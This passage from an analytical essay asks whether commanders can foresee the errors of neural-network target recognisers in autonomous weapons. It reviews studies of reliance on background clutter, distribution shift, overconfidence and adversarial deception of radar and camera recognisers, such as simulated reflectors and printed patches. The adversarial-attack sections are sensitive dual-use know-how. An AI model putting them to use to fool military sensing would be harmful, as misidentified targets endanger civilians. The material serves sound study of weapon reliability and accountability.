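| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
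| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 2.5% |

The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre of the image, so the position of the blanked square might have helped a network identify some of them. But a network given only this position was right just 5.2 per cent of the time.

These results show that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Shaya's background-only networks had no other information, whereas a network given the whole image could in theory ignore the background.

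Other experiments suggest that it doesn't. Shaya summarises one by Belloni and colleagues, who took a network that scored 98 per cent on MSTAR and removed the clutter from the images. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent it scored when they hid the vehicle. The blanking itself may have caused some of that fall, since the network had presumably never been trained on images without clutter. But when Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter, accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

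Li and colleagues calculated how much the clutter contributes. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle (V), radar shadow (S) and clutter (C), and replaced these regions with random noise in every possible combination. Each time they recorded *f*, the network's raw score for the correct label. The contribution of the clutter is the average amount by which *f* rises when the clutter comes back, over all the orders in which one could restore the three regions:

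⅓[*f*(C) − *f*(none)] + ⅙[*f*(V, C) − *f*(V)] + ⅙[*f*(S, C) − *f*(S)] + ⅓[*f*(V, S, C) − *f*(V, S)]

Game theorists call this a Shapley value and use it to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across the eight networks and exceeded the vehicle's in four. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also had the largest share from clutter. In the smallest network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for four of the ten types, so restoring the vehicle lowered the score for the correct label on average. The exact shares depend on using noise in place of a missing region, but a substantial contribution from clutter is consistent with the other experiments.

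A recogniser can use the surrounding grass to identify a vehicle. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect its radar reflections. The brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground also differed between vehicle types, and these differences were similar in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this ratio, the clutter (radar reflections from the background) contributed less to the networks' decisions, though the larger networks still used its texture.

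The precautions Branwen describes did not prevent this. Shaya's network started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and Shaya flipped and shifted the images and adjusted their contrast. A second network, which other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did even better on the MSTAR background, at 79.2 per cent. Both networks scored 99.1 per cent on whole images, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have seen no difference. The background is also unsafe to rely on, because the network did better in unfamiliar scenes when Shaya hid it.

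The experiments show that a recogniser can have this flaw despite a nearly perfect test score. They do not establish that any weapon in service has it, because MSTAR is a research collection and an arms manufacturer may have better images.

### Do real weapons work this way?

Wood (2024) found that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use follow fairly clear targeting criteria, usually without any AI, which is a reason not to generalise from opaque neural networks to autonomous weapons as a whole. Some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by their vibrations, noise or radar reflections. The close-in guns that defend against missiles mainly use an object's speed and heading. An officer who knows these criteria can predict some likely mistakes, for example that a munition that reacts to a tank's vibrations might also react to a large bulldozer. Wood adds that where weapons do use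 opaque AI, its task often leaves little room for a mistaken target, as when it flies a fighter jet in close combat with another.

This is a good reason not to call every autonomous weapon opaque. But it doesn't apply to weapons that recognise targets in camera images, nearly all of which now use neural networks. Wood expected AI in weapons to spread quickly, and the war in Ukraine has since provided examples.

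The Russian drone with the readable code is one of them. It was a Molniya, a small winged aircraft, carrying an Nvidia module of a type designed to run neural networks. It exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe the wreckage proves Russia lets AI choose the final target. But the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and its debris killed the civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), so the deaths are not clear evidence of a recognition error.

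Ukraine has tried something similar. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article, describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. When the drones entered a set area, they lost contact with their operators, then searched for and attacked targets on their own. The developer who described the experiment said people later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

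More such recognisers are likely. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train AI for drones, as Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. Footage from so many places and seasons should make a network less likely to rely on one kind of grass or weather, but it would not remove a cue that appears with tanks throughout the war, such as fresh track marks in the mud.

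### Knowing what it does without reading how

Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same recogniser is in an autonomous weapon, nobody checks the video before the weapon attacks. Wood and Rebera add that people may be unable to guard against such errors by restricting where the weapon operates, because they may not know which errors are possible.

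Opacity does not by itself prevent people from learning how a recogniser behaves. The radar researchers discovered the role of the clutter by changing the images and watching what happened to the labels and scores, without working out what any individual weight meant. In the same way, testers can learn that a recogniser mistakes buses for tanks at dusk by showing it buses at dusk. So even if nobody can read a network's rule, somebody could satisfy the weak reading of half (a), and the middle reading for the conditions that testers have covered.

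## How well can failures in new conditions be foreseen?

Testers cannot cover every condition in which an army will use a munition. The data a network receives in use can differ from the data engineers trained and tested it on, which researchers call distribution shift. Target recognisers can hardly avoid it, because a vehicle's radar image depends on the sensor and the surroundings as well as the vehicle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes simulators as the only viable way to produce enough training images. If engineers train a recogniser on simulated images, even its first image of a real vehicle will differ from the training data.

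Familiar objects can look different when snow covers the farmland, the manufacturer fits a different camera, or the munition circles higher and views them from a steeper angle. A commander will notice snow, and the munition's instruments can record the angle. But hardly anyone would notice that overnight rain had cooled the soil, which changes the background in an infrared image.

The proportion of tanks to tractors in an area can change even though each vehicle looks just as it did in the tests. The enemy may withdraw its tanks, or refugees may cross the farmland on tractors. No single image shows this change, but a commander with good intelligence about the area may know about it.

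The munition can also encounter an object of a kind missing from its training images, such as a combine harvester with an unloading pipe that sticks out like a gun barrel. To foresee this, the commander would need a list of the vehicles in the training images and some idea of which vehicles local farmers use. Someone has to notice any change in conditions before the launch, because nobody checks the munition's images afterwards.

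### Two calculations

Suppose the recogniser labels 95 per cent of tanks as tanks and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. How far to trust its alarms still depends on how common tanks are. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 vehicles.

| | 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank | Half the vehicles are tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Tanks labelled as tanks | 95 | 4,750 |
| Other vehicles labelled as tanks | 198 | 100 |
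| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 98% |

If the testers used equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, they would find that 98 per cent of alarms were right. Over farmland with few tanks, two alarms in three would be wrong, even though the network works exactly as before. This failure is fairly easy to foresee. Anyone who knows how often the network detects a tank and how often it mistakes another vehicle for one can estimate the mix of traffic and calculate the share of false alarms before the launch.

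A change in appearance is harder, because it alters the rates themselves. Say the false alarm rate is 2 per cent in tested conditions and 30 per cent in shifted ones, and call the share of encounters that are shifted *s*. The overall rate is then

(1 − *s*) × 2% + *s* × 30%

which is 4.8 per cent if a tenth of encounters are shifted and 16 per cent if half are. The testers measured the 2 per cent. They could measure the 30 per cent too, if somebody told them which conditions to try. But *s* depends on where and when the army will fight and on which differences matter to this network, and nobody understands that share in advance.

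The average can also mislead a commander about a single launch. Encounters in shifted conditions tend to cluster, because if there is snow under one tractor, there is usually snow under the next. If three civilian vehicles pass, no tank appears and the errors are independent, the munition has about a 6 per cent chance of diving on one of the vehicles in tested conditions and a 66 per cent chance in shifted ones.

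### Recognisers away from home

The 30 per cent is invented, but real recognisers have lost much of their accuracy in new conditions. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental recogniser, described in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Simpson was more worried that it was 90 per cent confident, or "confidently wrong" as he put it, and he blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we cannot tell which change caused the errors.

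Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had similar trouble in the field. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that the recognisers eventually worked well enough in deserts. She said that in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine they failed on snow and on tanks, including tanks that had lost their turrets. These reports seem mostly to describe objects that the software missed. A munition that fails to recognise a tank keeps circling. The reports don't show how often it would mistake a tractor for a tank.

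Radar researchers have tested recognisers by changing one condition at a time. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, compared ten recognisers. The table shows the best result any of them achieved after each change.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
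| Steeper viewing angle | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction the vehicle faces | 29.0% |

Part of each drop comes from having fewer training images than in the first row, but that cannot be the main reason for the worst results. The polarisation and viewing-angle tests each used 24,361 training images, yet their best scores differ by more than 40 points. Few people would guess this order. Someone who can recognise a lorry from the front can usually recognise it from the side, and might well expect a different radar band to cause more trouble than a new viewing angle.

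In Shaya's closer study of scenes and angles, a network that scored 96.8 per cent on new images from its training scenes scored 22.8 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Misleading backgrounds explain only a little of this drop, because accuracy was still just 30.8 per cent when Shaya hid them. *ATRNet-STAR* suggests that buildings and trees also contribute, because they can hide part of a vehicle from the radar or add reflections of their own.

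Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the gap between the test viewing angle and the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent with a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent with 30 and 26 per cent with 45. Since the angle is known, an officer could use these results to predict failures, but only roughly, because accuracy at the 15-degree gap ranged from 37 to 73 per cent depending on the angles involved.

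In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on 30 vehicle types at two angles and on the other 10 at only one of those angles, then tested it at the angle those 10 lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised 9 per cent of the images of the 10 types, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5 per cent of those images as one of the 30 fully trained types. It recognised those 30 types quite well, so a tester who tried only them would have thought the network competent at that angle.

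All these radar tests are harder than the munition's task in one respect, because the networks had to tell 40 civilian vehicle models apart. A munition only needs to separate tanks from everything else, so mistaking one van for another would not matter. The size of the performance drops therefore does not carry over directly, but there is no obvious reason to think that performance would hold up when telling tanks from tractors.

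### Newer models and easy pictures

The large general models of late 2026 still make odd mistakes, though they see much better than their predecessors and might do better than these small, specialised recognisers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them about pictures. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On average, these five got all four variants right four times each in 86 per cent of the groups, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in 92 per cent.

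Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was pointing, accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones.

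About half of the lost consistency came from models that gave different answers to the same question on different tries. The munition's network is frozen, so it would not vary in this way. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The test also used only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary pictures.

The pattern of the errors is more worrying, because it can make them hard to foresee. Among the top 12 models, in most groups with any failure, only one variant caused it. In one group about spatial relations, the 18 models failed a single variant in 78 of 108 attempts and the other three variants in only 11 of 324. Someone who had tested only those three would have had little reason to suspect the fourth.

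### Why the confidence score may give no warning

The recogniser's confidence score can stay high in unfamiliar conditions, in which case the munition would not keep circling. In the earlier example, raw scores of 5 for "tank", 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "lorry" gave a confidence score of 0.94. Suppose a combine harvester gets raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 for the same labels. Every score is four points lower, which suggests that the harvester fits none of the labels well. But the confidence score is still 0.94, because the formula that produces it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. The formula therefore cannot indicate that an object fits none of the labels.

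Training also tends to make the scores more extreme. The usual measure of error keeps falling as the gap between the correct label's score and the others widens, even after the network labels an image correctly. This pushes confidence on the training images towards 1, and features that happen to appear in a new image can produce the same large gap.

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Engineers can correct an overconfident network after training. A common method divides the raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. Dividing scores of 5, 2 and 1 by 2, for example, lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.74, which is below the munition's threshold of 0.9. But engineers choose the constant using images from known conditions, and it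 stays the same if accuracy falls in new ones. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods on data that differed from the training data and found that traditional corrections made after training fall short.

There has been progress since then. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife-camera pictures, and tested them on real changes such as a different scanner or place. Confidence was more accurate in models built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained by others on huge general collections. Averaging several networks also helped. For single networks, the most effective correction was adding pictures of unrelated textures to the images used to choose the constant.

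Roschewitz and colleagues found that when that last remedy improved calibration in shifted conditions, it often worsened calibration in the original ones. An engineer who adjusts the munition's scores this way has to decide in which conditions they should be most trustworthy, and the right decision depends partly on the unknown share *s*.

### Can people predict the errors?

A person might learn where the recogniser goes wrong even if its own confidence is a poor guide. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply those rules to predict its output. The middle reading of half (a) sets a similar test for an officer, who must say which vehicles the recogniser gets wrong and when.

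People seem to start from the misleading assumption that what is hard for them is also hard for a machine. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people lowered their opinion of a model's accuracy more after a mistake on an "easy" task than after one on a hard task. This would be sensible if a person had made the mistake, because someone who cannot add 12 and 7 will probably struggle with calculus.

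But in Kelly and colleagues' study, how hard people found a question was a bad guide to how well models did on it. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do better on the types that people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. The researchers had picked questions that models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, among the final questions, models did no better on those that all four human testers solved than on those that only three solved.

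Distorted images give much the same result. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the mistakes of people and image classifiers, and found that one person's mistake on an image predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. An officer's sense that they could still tell a tank from a tractor in a snowy field is therefore some evidence that other officers could too, but little evidence that the munition could.

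People can misplace more trust in a more capable system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judged a language model's likely performance on one question after seeing it succeed or fail on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not match their expectations. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers elsewhere had encouraged people to rely on them. The models are now old and dealt with text, so the study is better evidence of how people extend trust than of how current recognisers perform. A commander who has watched a munition correctly pick out ten tanks may well extend trust in the same way.

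### Can another model predict them?

Models are a better guide to each other's mistakes than people are. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual puzzles by cause. On puzzles that five or more models got wrong, a median of 80 per cent of those models failed for the same reason. The errors therefore have a pattern that a program might learn, even if people would not expect it.

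Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained a second network, the "mentor", to look at an image and predict whether an image classifier would label it correctly. They scored the mentor separately on images the classifier got right and images it got wrong, then averaged the two scores, so that guessing would give 50 per cent. Their best mentor scored 70.4 per cent across ordinary, distorted and deliberately manipulated photographs, while predictions based on the classifier's own confidence scored 65.1 per cent. Mentors trained on one classifier's errors did almost as well on a classifier of a different design.

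This is clearly better than guessing, but it would be a weak basis for launching a weapon. If the mentor did equally well on both groups, it would miss about three errors in ten. The mentor's score also depended heavily on its training images. With small pictures, a mentor that Han and Zhang trained on slightly manipulated images scored 74.3 per cent, while one trained on heavily manipulated images scored 49.7 per cent, no better than chance.

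For language models, forecasts of this kind have also done better than the model's own confidence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) recounts work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who found this across more than 100 tasks.

Another approach estimates the error rate in a new place without predicting individual errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) does this for radar detectors using unlabelled data, and most estimates from its best method were within 0.1 of the true error rate. Such estimates could reveal a collapse like Maven's in the Philippines, but they are too coarse for the munition's false alarms, since an error of 0.1 is five times the 2 per cent that the testers measured. The method also uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, so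 it would presumably be less accurate if the proportion of tanks changed.

All of these tools except the language-model forecasts need images or signals from the new conditions. An army could first send a reconnaissance drone over the farmland, then run the munition's recogniser and a mentor on the drone's pictures. Without such pictures, the commander has to judge from a description of the conditions, such as "snow, late afternoon, steep angle". The best available guide is then how the recogniser did in the most similar conditions tested.

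### What more data can do

The optimistic reply is that engineers can make new conditions familiar by collecting more varied images. Measurements in *ATRNet-STAR* partly support this. Each doubling of the number of training images raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points, but the test did not deliberately change the conditions.

Training on other radar images beforehand also helped in changed conditions, but it helped most with the changes that did the least harm without it. *ATRNet-STAR* compared two networks of the same design, one of which had first been trained on a large collection of radar images. After a change of radar band, that network scored 89.2 per cent and the other scored 70.7. The scores were 84.6 and 67.1 per cent after a change of polarisation, and 19.5 and 15.8 per cent after a change of scene.

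Variety in the training images also has to suit the conditions the network will face. Shaya tested networks on images taken at an angle of 45 degrees. A network trained on images from 30 degrees scored 71 per cent, but the score fell to 64 per cent when half of the training images came from 15 degrees instead, because fewer came from the angle that resembled the test. A larger collection would avoid this trade-off, but engineers would still have to know which conditions to include.

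General models are also improving quickly. On the visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, the consistency score rose from 74 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 90 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If recognisers in weapons could match that, many of the failures described here would become rarer. But a small munition probably cannot carry a computer that runs such a model, and three of the smaller models in the study got only 19 to 42 per cent of all the groups consistently right.

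In Ukraine, Project Maven's detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the software, sometimes overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026) in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The scores began to recover, but Manson told The Wire China that this took time, and that the delay matters most in the opening days of a war. The most useful images came from the war itself, so they did not exist when somebody had to decide whether the software was ready for it.

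## What does an enemy who sets out to deceive the recogniser change?

An enemy that wants to save its tanks will look for whatever the munition's network handles worst, whereas snow falls on the farmland regardless of how well the network handles it. The earlier calculation of the false alarm rate took *s*, the share of encounters in shifted conditions, to depend on time and place. An enemy that learns how to create those conditions can push *s* towards 1, and can also search for conditions in which the false alarm rate is higher than the 30 per cent used in that calculation.

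An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that the alteration must leave the true class unchanged, so that a person would still label the input correctly. Under this definition, an image of a tank with a pattern on its roof is an adversarial example if every soldier still sees a tank but the network does not. A net that hides the tank from everybody is ordinary camouflage.

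### Why such inputs exist

In the best-known early cases, the changes were too small for people to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced their effect to the network's simple arithmetic. A network mostly multiplies and adds, they argued, so it behaves almost linearly, and a small change in the brightness of one point causes a proportional change in the score. An image has so many points that tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in the score.

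Suppose the munition's score for "tank" were just a weighted sum of its 327,680 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight were either 0.004 or −0.004. Changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, could then move the score by up to 327,680 × 0.004 × 1/255, or about 5.1, if every change pushed it in the same direction. That is enough to take "tank" from 5 to below the 2 for "tractor". Random changes of the same size would nearly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.009. Camera noise therefore almost never causes such an error, and ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal one.

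The confidence score may not reveal the deception. Goodfellow and colleagues visibly altered images of handwritten digits, but people could still read them. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

Real networks are less linear than this account assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version did not lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the altered image than in random directions. Small changes may still add up, but that probably doesn't fully explain why the altered image fools the network.

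*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause lies in the data, because pictures contain patterns that reliably go with a label but make no sense to people. Training rewards anything that reduces errors, so a network uses them as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail. A slight alteration to the picture can reverse these patterns.

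To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a network mislabelled it, for instance a dog as a cat, and then recorded the wrong label as the correct one. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered pictures. The alterations must therefore have carried real information that a network can use to recognise cats.

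This would also explain why a deception designed for one network often works on another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns. An enemy could therefore practise on a network of its own. The strong reading of half (a) requires someone to know which features the recogniser uses. The finding makes that look harder, because some of those features may mean nothing to people.

Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found evidence of one in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They compared a network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. Many of the smallest successful alterations exploited blind spots that only the first network had, while larger ones mostly exploited fragile patterns that all the networks used. If blind spots depend on the starting weights, retraining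 a recogniser from scratch could replace its old blind spots with new ones that nobody has looked for.

Another explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments suggesting that this is at least one cause. None of these explanations gives engineers a list of the inputs that would deceive a particular recogniser.

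### Attacks on radar and cameras

Many of the attacks researchers have tried on military sensing took place entirely inside a computer. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took eight networks that recognised the MSTAR vehicles with 96 to 99.7 per cent accuracy and slightly warped the test images, distorting the background more than the vehicle. On average, the networks then misidentified 78.6 per cent of the images they had previously recognised. This fits the evidence that such networks rely on the grass around the vehicle. But the researchers altered finished images, which an enemy on the ground cannot normally reach, and they acknowledge that producing the same distortion physically remains difficult.

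Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, weakened the echoes of ships in radar images. The share of ships that a detector missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false alarms rose from about 0.04 per image to 1. Zhang, Qin and Wang suggest that a jamming signal could have the same effect, but they tested the attack only on stored images. Because such an attack can also increase false alarms, an enemy that only wants to hide its own vehicles might make a recogniser more dangerous to everyone else.

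Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, came closer to battlefield conditions by simulating physical objects. They placed virtual metal reflectors on and around a vehicle, calculated the radar echoes, and had a computer search for the arrangement that most often deceived a recogniser.

| Simulated attack | Images the recogniser got wrong |
|---|---|
| One reflector, viewing angles known exactly | 99.2% |
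| One reflector, viewing angles known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Four reflectors, viewing angles unknown | 69.1% |
| The same, but the search used only views 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |
| Four reflectors placed at random | 7.4% |

The 99.2 per cent is the least realistic figure, because the researchers tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to find it. The 37.0 per cent comes from a different set-up, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much knowing the angles helps.

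Testing with randomly scattered reflectors can understate the danger from an enemy. A tester who saw only the 7.4 per cent figure would have concluded that reflectors hardly affect this recogniser, but an enemy that searched for a good arrangement would have deceived it about seven times in ten.

Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on imaging radar. Nobody knows how much of the 69.1 per cent would remain in the field. Their simulation leaves out shadows, background clutter, echoes that bounce between reflector and vehicle, and a radar that strays from its planned path. It also assumes that the enemy has good estimates of the radar's specifications and can position every reflector precisely. A tank may lose some of its protection when it moves, because the reflectors are arranged for one position of the vehicle against its background.

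Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested attacks outdoors, though with cameras instead of radar. They put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's score for the presence of an object fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal value. In computer tests, patterns around the car had lowered the scores most, but outdoors the patterns on the roof generally lowered them more, so tests in simulation can fail to identify the most effective attack.

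Their experiment shows that printed patterns can affect a detector viewing them from the air, but the researchers tested only one, older detector, whose weights they knew. A lower score also does not always mean that the detector missed the car. The researchers tried only to hide cars, whereas the farmer on the tractor would die from the opposite error, where the recogniser reports a tank that is not there.

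Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, found limited evidence of such attacks in the real world and argued that many are too unlikely to justify costly defences. But they were writing about "the average entity", and an army at war has an enemy with strong reasons to attempt them. That enemy can also collect wreckage. Ukrainian investigators were able to read the code of a crashed Russian drone. If an enemy could also recover the network's weights from a wreck, it would have the full knowledge of the network that many of these experiments assume.

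### What defences cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the most robust model labelled 78.8 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 62.1 per cent under an attack that could change each brightness value by at most 4/255 of the full range. The best undefended model labelled 91.0 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

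Some of that 12-point gap comes from differences in design. The defended ImageNet models scored 8.5 points lower on average than undefended networks of the same design. Bunzel's newest defended model dates from 2024, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar results for other networks, one of which scored 79.1 per cent on ordinary pictures and 53.1 per cent under attack.

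The munition's task is much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so these numbers do not apply to it, but the trade-off might. If it does, an army that defends its recogniser against deception accepts more errors when nobody is trying to deceive it, and some of those errors could be tractors mistaken for targets.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how strong the attack is. In the same 2026 measurements, one network scored 48.4 per cent against a standard attack and 42.4 per cent against a stronger one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defence stops the known attacks until somebody devises a better attack. Zhang and Qin tried three defences in turn against their warped radar images, which still deceived a network between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. NIST, the US standards institute, has described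 the available defences as "incomplete at best".

### From the average to the worst case

An average error rate describes how often a network errs when images are much like those in the test and nobody is choosing them to mislead it. Against an enemy, the more useful measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and would still label correctly after any alteration up to a stated size.

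Attacks can give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, such as the 62.1 per cent above, because a better attack may exist. Establishing a lower limit requires a proof. Checking every possible alteration exactly takes too much computation to be practical for networks of a useful size, so researchers look for guarantees that are easier to compute.

Certified robustness is a guarantee of this kind for a single image. One version relies on a number *L*, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the winning score leads the next one by *M*, then no alteration smaller than

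*M* ÷ (*L* × √2)

can change the label. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all the points. With a lead of 0.2 and an *L* of 1, the guarantee covers alterations up to about 0.14.

Brau and colleagues explain that engineers can build networks with a known *L*, which produce the guarantee along with the label for almost no extra computation. The munition could then apply a second threshold, to the size of the guaranteed region, and keep circling whenever the region was too small.

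The difficulty is that the region is usually small. *LipNeXt* (2026), which aims to make such networks work at a large scale, tests guarantees of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. In the munition's image, an alteration of size 1 could turn a single point from black to white, or change every point by less than half of the smallest brightness step. Neither guarantee would cover the invisible change in the earlier example, 1/255 at every point, which has a size of about 2.2. An enemy with paint and canvas could make larger changes, such as a tarpaulin that altered 1,000 points by half the brightness range, which would have a size of about 16.

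The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable. If the recogniser has mistaken a tractor for a tank, the certificate shows that it would make the same mistake with a slightly different image. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying a label as correct would require the network to have access to the correct label when it labels the image.

### Are people any harder to deceive?

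Armies used dummy tanks and netting long before neural networks existed, and a gunner who fires at an inflatable tank has also made a mistake that the enemy planned. It may therefore seem unfair to criticise the munition because an enemy can deceive it.

But officers have some idea of what will deceive a gunner. They can look at the dummy from the gunner's distance and judge for themselves. The image experiments described earlier suggest that this is sensible, since one person's mistakes predicted another's better than any model's mistakes did. An officer who looks at a printed pattern on a roof learns very little about whether it will deceive the munition, because an adversarial example is by definition one that people still recognise correctly.

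None of these studies measured how well soldiers know their own weaknesses. A network's weaknesses are easier to find in one respect, because testers can show it a million pictures overnight, far more than a gunner could look at. But a gunner who is fooled by a dummy can become suspicious and warn the others, whereas every munition with the same frozen weights will repeat the mistake until somebody notices it and changes the software.

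### Is it enough to know that deception is possible?

A commander might say that they already understand this limitation. They know that an enemy can deceive the recogniser, and nobody expects them to foresee the particular trick. If it is enough to foresee the harm in general terms, as Fischer and Tognazzini think, the commander can answer for the result.

An enemy who deceives the recogniser can also be responsible for its mistake. In the drunk driver case, a stranger who slips a drug into the driver's tea takes over responsibility for the crash, and an enemy who disguises a bus as a tank is in much the same position. But a driver who knew that strangers were drugging drinks in that café, and left his tea unattended, would have a much weaker excuse. So would a commander who launches the munition against an enemy known to use such tricks.

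Preventing the harm takes more specific knowledge. An artillery officer who knows how widely shells scatter can work out how far from a village to aim. A commander who knows only that the recogniser can be deceived has no such figure. That fact is equally true of every vehicle at every hour, so the commander can't use it to choose between launching at noon and launching at dusk.

Testers can supply something narrower by searching for deceptions as an enemy would. If they find that a certain pattern makes the recogniser mistake lorries for tanks, the commander can ask whether anyone has seen that pattern in the area. A manufacturer that never ordered such a search could have understood whatever it would have revealed. But a search that finds nothing does not rule out deceptions, because the enemy may be better at searching. The middle reading of half (a) concerns how often the recogniser errs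 in each kind of situation. Nobody on the commander's side can give that figure for a trick that only the enemy has thought of.

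## Can explanation methods supply the missing understanding?

Someone who knew which features the recogniser uses could predict some of its mistakes before a test or an enemy exposed them. The strong reading of half (a) requires this knowledge. Engineers look for it with explanation methods, which are techniques for identifying the features or internal processes that led to a network's output.

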